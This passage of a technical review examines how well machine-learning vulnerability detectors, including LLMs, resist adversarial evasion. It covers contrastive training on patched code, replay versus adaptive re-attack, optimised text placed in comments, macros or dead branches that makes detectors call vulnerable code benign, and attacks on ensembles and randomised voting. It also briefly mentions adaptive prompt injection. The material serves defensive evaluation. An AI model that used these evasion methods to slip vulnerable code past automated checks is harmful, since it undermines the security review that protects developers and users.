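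The contrastive loss accounted for less than a third of the improvement over CodeBERT. Training on the constructed pairs without this loss raised the share of pairs with both verdicts right from 4.9% to 9.0%. Raising the input limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens per function increased the share to 23.8%. Adding the contrastive loss brought it to 27.1%, and doubling the weight of the patched twins brought it to 32.6%. The share was only 7.2% when training included every other component but no patched twins. Lu and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

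The method also worked less well on unfamiliar vulnerabilities. One CVE can affect several functions, and the random split put some of these in training and others in testing. PatchCon got both verdicts right for 37.3% of pairs whose CVE also appeared in the training set, but for only 24.0% of pairs whose CVE appeared in neither the training nor the validation set. On 111 pairs from Linux vulnerabilities published in May 2025, more than a year after the newest in the main dataset, it got both right for 16.2% and both wrong for 10.8%. It got one verdict right in each of the remaining pairs, so its accuracy was 52.7%.

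Individual scores are similarly uneven. The repair for CVE-2024-0193 adds one condition that stops the kernel from using an invalid or freed object, and PatchCon's score fell from 0.74 to 0.26. The repair for CVE-2022-3113 adds a missing check for a failed memory allocation, but the score barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.999.

#### A smaller effect on another dataset

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, found almost no improvement from a contrastive loss. They collected 8,065 pairs, each containing a C or C++ function with a memory or resource flaw and its repaired version, and kept each pair in the same training batch. CodeBERT's accuracy on the 845 test pairs was 0.605 with ordinary training and 0.614 with the contrastive loss added. That is about 15 more functions classified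 correctly out of 1,690, which could easily be chance.

The contrastive loss raised the false-positive rate on repaired code from 39.5% to 41.9%. Together with the accuracies, these rates imply that recall also rose, from about 60.5% to 64.7%, so the detector flagged more of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much larger model fine-tuned without the contrastive loss, reached an accuracy of 0.627.

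The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Ievtushenko and colleagues trained their ordinary CodeBERT entirely on pairs, and most of PatchCon's improvement also came from pairs and longer inputs. The full PatchCon method reached an accuracy of 0.603, while Ievtushenko and colleagues got 0.605 without a contrastive loss. The datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither study shows that a contrastive loss alone can teach a detector to recognise repairs reliably.

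Ievtushenko and colleagues also gave their detectors help that wouldn't be available in real code review, where the reviewer doesn't yet know about the flaw. When a pair was longer than 1,500 characters, they kept only the lines that the repair had changed and up to eight lines of surrounding code. This prevented the model from cutting off the flaw, but it also indicated roughly where the flaw was.

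Even with this help, the contrastive CodeBERT got both verdicts right for only 39.5% of pairs similar to its training data. The share was 22.5% for new repair patterns, 19.8% for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and 18.9% for projects absent from training. Ievtushenko and colleagues point out that independent coin flips would get both verdicts right for 25% of pairs. But coin flips would also get both wrong for 25%, whereas a detector that always gave both members of a pair the same verdict would get exactly one right every time. Pairwise accuracy should therefore appear alongside the share of pairs with both verdicts wrong.

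#### No test under rewriting

Neither study tested its detectors on semantics-preserving rewrites. Lu and colleagues varied the type of weakness, the length of the function, the size of the repair and the age of the vulnerability. Ievtushenko and colleagues varied the pattern of repair, the project and the date. So their results don't show whether a detector that recognises a repair would still recognise it after someone renamed variables or restructured a loop.

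Contrastive training on repairs could make evasion easier, because it rewards a detector for reacting to small edits and neither loss specifically keeps a function's vector close to that of its rewritten version. A harmless new branch might then affect the detector much as a real check would. A defender could add rewrites to the training pairs to teach the model to place a vulnerable function close to its rewrites and far from its patched version.

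An evaluator can test whether a detector both withstands rewriting and recognizes patches by applying the same rewrites to a vulnerable function and its patched counterpart, and counting the pair as correct only if the detector classifies every version of both correctly. A detector that flags everything would score zero. A detector that treats any early `return` as evidence of a patch would also score zero, provided the rewrites include adding an early `return` inside a branch that never runs.

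## Attacking the detector again after hardening

Many studies test a hardened detector by replay. The researchers attack the original detector, store the rewrites that evaded it, train the detector, and count how many of the stored rewrites it now classifies correctly. In a re-attack, researchers create new rewrites to evade the trained detector. A replay shows whether training corrected the old mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that the training introduced or that the first attack missed.

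### Why replay overstates robustness

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives these scores to two rewrites of the vulnerable function `read_packet`. The scores are invented.

| Rewrite | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Add a comment | 0.30 (missed) | 0.85 (flagged) |
| Rename the variables | 0.65 (flagged) | 0.35 (missed) |

Only the version with the comment evaded the original detector, so it is the only one in the store. The hardened detector flags it, so replaying the store gives an attack success rate of zero, even though an attacker can still evade the detector by renaming the variables.

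Replay also makes the improvement look large, because the stored examples are all ones the original detector got wrong, so it scores 0% on them. Random guessing would score about 50%. Even retraining on the original data with different starting weights would probably correct some of the errors, since two trained models rarely make exactly the same ones. A fair replay would include such a retrained model for comparison.

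Replay has been common in research on code models. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced the renaming attack ALERT, and *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) both measure robustness as the share of stored adversarial examples that a retrained model classifies correctly. On a vulnerability dataset, ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 53.6% of the functions that CodeBERT had classified correctly. After fine-tuning on ALERT's rewrites of the training code, CodeBERT classified 88.1% of the stored examples correctly. Multiplying 53.6% by the remaining 11.9% gives an estimated attack success rate of about 6% after fine-tuning, but this estimate holds only if the attacker never tries new names.

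A year later, *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that searches a much larger pool of names taken from real code. Against three defended models, its success rate was up to 32 percentage points higher than those of earlier renaming attacks, so the models still had weaknesses that the older searches had missed.

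A retrained model can correctly classify most stored adversarial examples and still fail on nearly every new one generated against it. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an image classifier retrained on 50,000 adversarial images. The retrained classifier correctly classified 90.8% of a separate set of stored adversarial images, but a new attack on it still succeeded 99% of the time.

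### Preparing an attack against the defence

Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the term strictly, requiring that the attacker start after the defence is complete, know how it works, and be restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to redo the attack. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which also stops being a fair test once the developer has used the result to improve the model.

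Running an adaptive attack is not enough if the attack is poorly suited to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but the researchers got around all 13 using only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. They also found that adversarial training with a weak attack does not protect a model from a stronger one.

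An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that a weak attack is hard to recognise. A simple precaution is to run the same attack on the unhardened detector. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure against the hardened detector is little evidence that the hardening worked.

The same thing has happened with defences for language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations of prompt injection defences still used attacks that did not adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences that stopped most of a fixed set of attacks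 let through up to 50% once the attacker could observe the results and revise the text.

### STRIKE fine-tuning on fixed attack sets

Duan and colleagues reported one of the more favourable replay results for vulnerability detectors in September 2026. Their STRIKE attack restructures code with the help of a language model and then renames identifiers. To test it as a source of training data, they followed four steps:

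1. Split the test set into two parts, S₁ and S₂, that share no functions.
2. Attack each function in S₁ and keep a successful rewrite. If none succeeds, keep the one that most lowers the detector's confidence in the right answer.
3. Fine-tune the detector on the original training data plus these rewrites.
4. Attack the functions in S₂, store the successful rewrites as a fixed set, and measure the fine-tuned detector's accuracy on it.

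The researchers repeated the procedure with two older attacks, ALERT and CODA. CODA borrows structures and names from code with the opposite label. The table gives each fine-tuned detector's accuracy on the stored STRIKE rewrites.

| Source of training rewrites | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 64.9% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| CODA | 58.1% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 55.4% |
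| ALERT | 47.4% | 58.5% | 46.6% | 50.8% |

The detectors trained on STRIKE's rewrites did best, but the comparison favours STRIKE because only these detectors had trained on the type of attack used in this test. Those trained on ALERT's renamings did about as well as random guessing.

The 68.6% is the hardened detectors' accuracy on the stored rewrites, not an estimate of how often they would withstand STRIKE. Duan and colleagues report no new attack on the hardened detectors, and an attacker could try the stored rewrites before searching for better ones. STRIKE originally succeeded on about 98.5% of the functions that the detectors classified correctly, and 31.4% of the stored rewrites still worked after training. Reusing them would therefore succeed on roughly 31% of those functions, and a new search could only raise that figure. The stored sets also include safe functions, so the accuracy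 does not measure evasion alone.

It is also unclear which dataset these results describe. Duan and colleagues say the functions come from Juliet, but they report 21,854 functions for training, 2,732 for validation and 2,732 for testing, and an accuracy of 63.76% for CodeBERT. Zhang and colleagues give the same four numbers for Devign, which contains code from real projects. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it matters because Duan and colleagues checked the rewritten code by running it, which depends on having complete Juliet programs.

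### Complete resistance in six language models

Sun and colleagues attacked a detector again after hardening it. They first tested the attack on six language models that had not been hardened. Their benchmark has 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, of which 3,000 come from PrimeVul, 1,000 from BigVul and 1,000 from DiverseVul. They removed duplicates across the three sources and functions longer than 4,096 tokens. They prompted each model to classify a function as vulnerable or not and, if vulnerable, to identify the variable at fault.

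The attack adds a short piece of text that an algorithm has optimised to make the model answer "benign". The text goes into one of five harmless-looking positions: a variable name, a comment, an unused macro (a shorthand that the compiler expands before it reads the code), a disabled block, or a branch that never runs. Sun and colleagues optimised each text on only ten functions, then used it unchanged on all the others. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, random text of the same length in a comment succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for optimised text.

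Both of their main measures start from T, the set of vulnerable functions that a model flags before anyone rewrites them. The attack success rate for one position is the share of T that the model calls benign after the attack. Complete resistance is the share of T that it still flags under every attack:

complete resistance = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |T|

Rᵢ is the set of functions in T that the model still flags when the text is in position i. A refusal or an unreadable answer counts as resistance, although over 99.9% of answers were readable.

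The StarCoder2-15B results show why complete resistance is more informative than an average. Text prepared on another model succeeded at one position on 86.8% of the functions StarCoder2-15B had flagged, and at each of the other four positions on 4% or less. The average attack success rate is 18.8%, which makes the model look fairly robust. Its complete resistance, which accounts for an attacker using the position that works, is only 12.3%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the same approach for images, which is to find the most damaging attack on each one before averaging.

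In the next table, "transferred" means that Sun and colleagues prepared the text on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and "direct" means that they prepared it on the model under attack. The false-positive rates come from 500 safe functions.

| Model | Clean recall | Complete resistance, transferred | Complete resistance, direct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 0.32% | 0.13% | 16.8% |
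| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 5.00% | 0.12% | 70.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 12.28% | 9.61% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 0.62% | Not tested | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 13.00% | Not tested | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 55.96% | Not tested | 54.4% |

High clean recall gave little protection. CodeAstra, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions (69%), but only four of those detections withstood all five direct attacks. Even before the attacks, the model hardly distinguished vulnerable functions from safe ones, since it also flagged 70% of the safe functions.

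GPT-5-mini did far better than the others, at 55.96%, but it also flagged 54% of the safe functions, which few developers would accept from an automated check. These false alarms can't fully explain its resistance, because CodeAstra raised even more of them and resisted only 5% of the transferred attacks.

Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini less severely than the three models they attacked directly. Its weights are not public, so they tested it only with text transferred from other models. Renaming attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded 26.9% of the time with transferred text and 92.6% of the time with text prepared on the model itself. GPT-5-mini might show a similar gap. Preparing the renaming text on the 32-billion-parameter model instead of the 14-billion one raised the success rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This is some evidence that GPT-5-mini is harder to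 fool, but it does not show how well an attack prepared on GPT-5-mini itself would work.

Direct attacks were sometimes weaker than transferred ones. Against CodeAstra, the success rate for renaming rose from 4.7% with transferred text to 85.4% with direct text, but the rate for the disabled block fell from 42.6% to 16.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the optimisation got stuck in the disabled-block case. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of text and count a function as resistant only if it withstands both.

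### Hardening Llama 3.1 8B and attacking it again

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to resist the attack. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data contained unmodified vulnerable functions, versions of them attacked in each of the five positions, and 500 safe functions. After three passes through this data, they optimised new text against the hardened model and tested it on functions not used in training.

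| | Before hardening | After hardening and re-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success through names | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Success through comments | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Success through disabled blocks | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Success through macros | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Success through unreachable branches | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Success through at least one position | 99.87% | 96.12% |
| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
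| Clean recall | 31.04% | 24.72% |

The training almost completely stopped attacks that used comments and disabled blocks, but renaming became about twice as effective. Testing with comments alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect. The average attack success rate across the five positions fell by nearly half, from 67% to 35%, but the share of flagged functions that an attacker could hide by choosing the best position fell by less than four percentage points.

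Sun and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to variable names. The training mix may also have affected the results, because only vulnerable functions appeared in rewritten form, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment with UniXcoder. The model could have learned to treat strange text in comments as a warning sign, which would explain why attacks through comments stopped working and why clean recall fell. Adding the same text to safe functions and counting the false alarms would test this explanation. Sun and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the hardened model.

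#### The result in counts

Complete resistance is a share of the functions that the detector flags, so it says little without clean recall. Multiplying the two gives the share of all vulnerabilities that the detector catches under attack:

- **Before hardening:** 31.04% of 5,000 is 1,552 flagged vulnerabilities, and 0.13% of those is about 2.
- **After hardening:** 24.72% of 5,000 is 1,236 flagged vulnerabilities, and 3.88% of those is about 48.

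Complete resistance rose by a factor of 30 after hardening, but if an attacker tried all five positions, the detector would still miss 4,952 of the 5,000 vulnerabilities and catch only 48. These counts are projections onto the full benchmark, because the researchers tested the hardened model on only part of it.

Hardening also made the detector worse on unmodified code, where it would catch 316 fewer of every 5,000 vulnerabilities. Suppose a share q of the vulnerable code comes from attackers who try all five positions, and the rest is unmodified. Per 5,000 vulnerabilities, hardening then gains 46q detections and loses 316(1 − q). The gain and loss are equal when q is 316/362, or about 87%. Below that share, the hardened detector would catch fewer vulnerabilities overall than the original.

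### How far the re-attack result reaches

The experiment hardened only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with one training recipe, so it does not show that adversarial training fails in general. The model was already a weak detector, and a better one might lose less clean recall or gain more resistance. Adding attack text to the safe training functions, or repeating the attack during training, might also have helped. Still, after training against all five attack positions, the detector remained highly vulnerable at two of them.

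Chance could account for part of the increase in the direct renaming attack's success rate. When Sun and colleagues repeated the attack on the original Llama with three different sets of ten functions, its success rate averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. They report only one run against the hardened model, with a success rate of 89.56%. The increase is much larger than the variation across the three sets, but its exact size is uncertain.

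The 3.88% is probably too high, because a more thorough attacker could have tried other methods. Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing an attack around the new defence, but the researchers re-ran the same optimisation. They also report no test of transferred text on the hardened model, although transferred text in comments had worked better than direct text on the original Llama (64.5% against 42.0%). Moving the comment elsewhere in the function had raised the success of direct text on the original model from 42.0% to 74.9%, so the hardened model's 0.16% may hold only for the position it trained on.

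The true success rate could also be lower than 89.56% if some rewrites broke the code. Sun and colleagues did not prove that the rewritten programs behave identically when run. The main doubt concerns renaming, which is also where the hardened model did worst. The replacement rule printed in the paper is a plain text substitution. Applied literally to a variable called `len`, it would also alter a call to `strlen`, and the researchers' compiler settings did not reject calls to undeclared functions. Their actual program may avoid this error.

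Sun and colleagues also tried two defences that need no retraining. Voting over renamed copies of the code helped little, and stripping comments and preprocessor text had no effect on renaming or unreachable branches.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected advice for testing defences after other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences did not work. The questions below apply the same kind of scrutiny to vulnerability detectors.

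1. Did the researchers prepare the attack after the final round of training? If not, the result is a replay, and the real attack success rate is probably higher.
2. Did they adapt the attack to the defence? Re-running the old attack program is a minimum, and a serious attempt also looks for whatever the defence relies on.
3. How well does the same attack work on the unhardened detector? An attack that fails there is too weak to test anything.
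4. Does the score count a vulnerability as safe from evasion only if it survives every attack? An average over attacks can hide one that nearly always works.
5. Do the attacks include types of rewrite that were absent from training, and the old stored examples as well as the new ones?
6. What happened to clean recall and to the false-positive rate? Both should come from the same test set before and after hardening, preferably one that includes patched twins.
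7. How many of the successful rewrites still contain the vulnerability, and how did the researchers check?
8. Which model did they test, how many times did they repeat the training and the attack, and how much did the results vary?
9. Out of all the vulnerabilities in the test set, how many does the detector catch under attack? If a paper gives only percentages, multiply clean recall by complete resistance and by the number of vulnerable functions.

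## Combining several detectors or several versions of the code

Training Llama 3.1 8B on attacked code blocked some attacks but not others, so a defender may hope that an ensemble will catch what one detector misses. An ensemble can use different models to classify the same code, which helps if the models have different weaknesses. It can also use one model to classify several rewritten copies of the code, which helps if a further random change stops the attacker's edit from working. ZigZag's paired classifiers fit neither design well, because they share one set of features.

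### What each combination rule does to the errors

Suppose each detector misses 30% of vulnerable code under attack and wrongly flags 10% of safe code. If the detectors make their errors independently, the rule for combining them has these effects:

| Rule | Vulnerable code missed | Safe code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 30% | 10% |
| Two detectors, flag if either does | 9% | 19% |
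| Two detectors, flag only if both do | 51% | 1% |
| Three detectors, flag if any does | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three detectors, majority vote | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Under an any-alarm rule, the ensemble misses a vulnerable function only if every detector misses it, so two detectors that each miss 30% would together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. They pass a safe function only if neither flags it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time. In the earlier example with 950 safe functions, a second detector would raise false alarms from 95 to about 180. A majority vote of three removes most false alarms but less than a third of the misses, because an attacker has to fool only two of the three.

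Averaging combines the detectors' scores instead of their verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40 average 0.58, so one confident detector gets the function flagged even though the other two would pass it. But scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05 average 0.42, so an attacker who lowers one detector's score far enough can override two detectors that correctly flag the function.

Lowering a single detector's threshold also reduces misses and increases false alarms. An ensemble that flags code when any of its detectors does is therefore worth using only if it misses fewer vulnerabilities than the best single detector at the same false-positive rate.

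### When detectors fail on the same code

The 9% figure assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they miss exactly the same functions, both detectors miss a share of 0.09 + 0.21ρ. This is 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1, which is no better than one detector. False alarms may not overlap in the same way, so in the worst case the pair still misses 30% of the vulnerable code and wrongly flags 20% of the safe code.

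With three or more detectors, the correlation between each pair is not enough to predict how often all of them miss. Suppose each of three detectors misses 30% of vulnerable code and each pair misses 9% together, as if they were independent. The share that all three miss could still be anything from 0% to 9%, compared with 2.7% under full independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this joint failure rate limits every scheme that picks one of its members' answers, including any vote. On one mathematics benchmark, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems, over twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. On programming tasks graded by running the code, the joint failure rate was 7.9%. None of the tasks involved finding vulnerabilities, but the limit applies there too, so an ensemble's recall cannot exceed the share of vulnerable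 code that at least one member flags.

Detectors under attack are unlikely to fail independently, because the attacker gives them all the same edited code, and an edit prepared on one model often works on others. Sun and colleagues prepared text on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and tested it on two other models. Placed in a disabled block, the text hid 99.03% of the 1,552 vulnerable functions that Llama 3.1 8B had flagged and 98.84% of the 1,121 that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had flagged. That leaves about 15 and 13 functions, so an any-alarm ensemble of the two would keep at most 28 of its original detections.

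Other pairs of detectors share fewer weaknesses. Text in a comment fooled CodeAstra on 78.6% of the functions it had flagged but StarCoder2-15B on only 4.0%. An attacker might still defeat an ensemble of the two, because transferred text does usually fool StarCoder2 in only one position, an unused macro. A program can contain both a comment and a macro, so the attacker could aim a different edit at each detector. Sun and colleagues did not test such combinations, and one text might weaken the effect of the other.

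Hardening every detector in an ensemble the same way could make their weaknesses more alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples crafted against adversarially trained image classifiers transferred to other models better than those crafted against ordinary classifiers, and transferred best to other adversarially trained classifiers. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with vulnerability detectors. A defender who combines hardened detectors should at least test whether examples that fool one also fool the others.

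In neighbouring fields, how well an ensemble resists evasion depends on how it combines its detectors' outputs. For text-message spam, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that ensembles resisted manipulation best when a minority of detectors was enough to flag a message, and that requiring agreement made them easier to evade. For network intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that transferred attacks succeeded 60% of the time against majority voting and 55% against averaged scores, and that some single models did better than the ensembles. Both findings fit the arithmetic above, since voting and averaging fail once an attack fools enough of the detectors.

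### Combining different models on ordinary code

Most experiments with ensembles of vulnerability detectors measure accuracy without an attacker. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, a different group from the one that tested the universal texts, fine-tuned five code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They compared three methods:

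- **Bagging** trains five copies of one model on different random samples of the training data and combines their votes or scores.
- **Boosting** trains copies of one model in turn, giving more weight to functions that earlier copies got wrong.
- **Stacking** trains a small second model to turn the outputs of several different language models into one verdict.

On Devign, where nearly half of the functions are vulnerable, boosting raised the F1 of StarCoder2-15B from 60.9% to 64.2%. On ReVeal, where only about one function in ten is vulnerable, bagging and stacking scored below all the individual models they were compared with. Boosting still helped there, raising StarCoder2's recall from 31.1% to 43.0%. The reported precision implies that boosting caught about 27 more of the 228 vulnerable test functions and raised about 57 more false alarms.

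Sun, Li and colleagues describe ensembles as more robust, but they tested no attacks and only unmodified code, so their results don't show whether an ensemble is harder to evade. In their tests, five versions of CodeLlama-13B, saved at different points in the same training run, gave conflicting predictions on 1,683 of Devign's 2,732 test functions. Voting could correct some of the errors, but the disagreement also suggests that many individual predictions are close to arbitrary.

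Another way to get varied predictions is to train each model on a different form of the program. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained one model on source text, one on syntax trees and one on control-flow graphs, which show the order in which a program's statements can run. The source-text model alone had an F1 of 0.73, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.75. The best rule flagged a function if the source-text model did or if both of the others did, and it reached 0.78.

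The 0.78 is hard to accept as reported. The rule keeps every alarm from the source-text model, so it can't raise fewer false alarms than that model. Yet the published precision and recall imply that false alarms fell from about 29 to 24 for every 100 vulnerable functions. The precision and recall may be averages over both classes, or the figures may come from different runs. Grasso and colleagues also used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions and tested no attacks.

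Adding a model that takes syntax trees without names might reduce the weaknesses that an ensemble's models share. Besides the full syntax trees, Grasso and colleagues tried a version without names or literal values, on which CodeBERT reached an F1 of 0.67. Renaming a variable does not change this model's input, so it cannot change the model's prediction. An any-alarm ensemble that included the model would keep its correct alarms under every renaming attack, but also its false alarms. The ensemble that Grasso and colleagues tested used the full versions, which include the names.

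### Voting over rewritten copies

Running one model on several rewritten copies of the code requires no second model, but the copies must preserve behaviour, and many published rewriting rules do not. Hort and colleagues used the 16 rules that had passed their inspection, which gave an average of 6.3 rewritten copies per Devign function. They combined the verdicts on the copies and the original by majority voting, by averaging, and by using weights chosen to maximise accuracy on separate validation data. The table gives the better version of each method.

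| Method | VulBERTa accuracy | PLBART accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Majority vote over copies | 51.4% | 48.1% |
| Averaged scores over copies | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Weighted copies | 52.3% | 59.2% |

None of the three methods improved either model, and the majority vote was less accurate than calling every function safe, which would score about 54%. Averaging the two models' scores on the original function gave 62.5%, still below VulBERTa alone. The best combination of both models with the copies reached 60.6%.

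Voting probably lowered accuracy on ordinary code because the individual votes were hardly better than guesses. Rewriting changed 49% of the predictions, and with only two labels, each change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If VulBERTa's right and wrong predictions changed equally often, its accuracy on the rewritten copies would be 0.647 × 0.51 + 0.353 × 0.49, or about 50%. Voting improves accuracy only when the individual votes are right more than half the time. Hort and colleagues did not test an attacker, so voting could still have made evasion harder.

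Sun and colleagues tested voting against an attack that renamed identifiers and was prepared on the target model. They made five copies of each function, renamed up to two identifiers at random in each copy, and took the majority verdict.

| Model | Attack success without voting | With voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% | 8.9 points |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% | 2.7 points |
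| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% | 1.6 points |

Renaming only a few identifiers often leaves the attacker's name in place. In a function with eight identifiers, renaming two at random misses that name in 75% of the copies. The name would then survive in at least three of the five copies, enough to decide the vote, about 90% of the time. This defence also targets only renaming, so any misleading comment or unreachable branch would remain in every copy.

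### EnBecome and its certified bound

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, reported much larger reductions with heavier randomisation. Their method, EnBecome, needs no retraining and uses only the model's verdicts. It makes 100 copies of the code. In each copy, it randomly picks about 90% of the identifiers and inserts, replaces or deletes some of their characters, changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The final answer is the majority verdict over the copies.

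On defect detection with CodeBERT, EnBecome lowered the average attack success rate from 42.4% to 9.7%, while accuracy hardly changed (from 61.9% to 62.2%). The success rate fell from 46.8% to 8.7% for ALERT, which renames identifiers, and from 44.4% to 11.7% for CODA, which also changes the structure. Against two defences that retrain the model, attacks still succeeded 21.8% and 27.3% of the time on average. EnBecome took 0.72 seconds per function, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 seconds for the retrained models. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 did not improve the results further.

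The defence was less effective on other models. The ALERT attack's success rate fell from 79.1% to 25.5% on GraphCodeBERT and from 86.5% to 30.0% on StarCoder. StarCoder's accuracy was only about 50% with or without the defence, so its predictions were of little use even when stable. The attack success rates also combine all defect-detection samples, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities an attacker could hide.

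EnBecome reports a certified bound as well, meaning a number of identifiers that an attacker could change without changing the majority verdict. The argument is easiest to follow with an example:

1. A function has ten names. Each copy disguises nine of them, chosen at random, and leaves one alone.
2. An attacker renames three. In 30% of the copies, the name left alone is one of the attacker's. In the other 70%, all three of the attacker's names are disguised.
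3. If a disguise hides a name completely, those 70% look exactly like copies of the original function and get the same verdicts.
4. The attack can therefore change at most 30% of the verdicts. If the model flagged all 100 copies of the original, the true share of flagged copies is at least 93.3%, with 99.9% confidence. At least 63.3% of the copies would still be flagged after the attack, so the majority would hold.

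If the code has h names, each copy leaves k of them alone, and the attacker changes r, then the share of copies that contain at least one changed name is β = 1 − C(h − r, k)/C(h, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate holds if p₁ − βp₂ > 0.5, where p₁ and p₂ are the lower and upper limits on the share of copies with the original verdict. In the example, it covers four changed names but not five, even though all 100 copies agreed.

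On defect detection, the average certified bound for CodeBERT was 1.63 names, in functions that averaged 6.55 names. On average, 29% of a function's names were certified. In a separate comparison of five models, CodeBERT's average bound was 1.85 names and its certified share was 22%, while the other four models had shares between 13% and 24%. Most functions therefore have no guarantee against an attacker who renames every variable, which is as easy as renaming two.

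The proof also has two gaps. Step 3 assumes that a disguise removes every trace of the original name, but Han and colleagues only edit the name's characters, and a model may still detect `length` in `lenQgth`. Replacing every disguised name with the same neutral word would close this gap. The formula also multiplies β by p₂, which assumes that the model's prediction is independent of which names stay visible. That may not hold, so subtracting β alone would be safer. Until someone fixes both gaps, the bound is better treated as an estimate than a guarantee.

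Even a repaired proof would cover only changes to names, not comments, preprocessor text, unreachable branches, restructured loops or split functions. The experiment with CODA suggests that random renaming can also disrupt attacks that change some structure, but the certificate gives no limit for those attacks. A stable verdict can also be wrong, because a vote could consistently label a vulnerable function safe.

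### Testing the whole ensemble

Han and colleagues report no attack optimised against the vote itself. An adaptive test would need one, because an attack on a single model does not search for names that still work after random editing. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested ensembles of malware, intrusion and spam detectors against attackers who adapted. One attack combined several methods, and another used changes prepared on several substitute models. Ordinary ensembles and existing ensemble versions of adversarial training did not reliably resist these attacks. The researchers report that their own version reliably resisted them by training against several attacks at once and tuning the weight given to each.

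For source code, an attack on an ensemble has to target the combined verdict. If the ensemble flags a program whenever any member does, the tester should look for one version of the program that every member labels safe. If the ensemble uses a majority vote, the tester should look for a version that fools just enough members to change the result. Measuring each member's failure rate separately would not show whether such versions exist. The test should include edits prepared against one member and reused on the others, edits that lower all the members' scores together, and programs that combine edits aimed at different members. If the ensemble combines verdicts on renamed copies of the program, the test should also include added comments, dead branches and restructured code.

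When the copies of a function are generated at random, an edit that fools the model on one set may fail on the next, so the attacker should judge each edit by its average effect over many sets. The attacker may also get several attempts. If the model flags each copy with a probability of 60%, a majority vote over five independent copies flags the function 68% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five submissions goes undetected is 85%. Using more copies lowers this chance, provided the model flags well over half of them. An evaluator should submit each rewritten function repeatedly and count the ensemble as resistant to that rewrite only if it flags the function every time.

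Results for an ensemble should include the share of vulnerable functions that all members miss on the same rewritten program, since no voting rule can catch those. They should also include the ensemble's own false-positive rate on the patched versions of these functions. If two detectors each flag 40% of patched functions, an ensemble that flags a function whenever either detector does could flag up to 80% of them.

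## Removing comments and normalising code before detection

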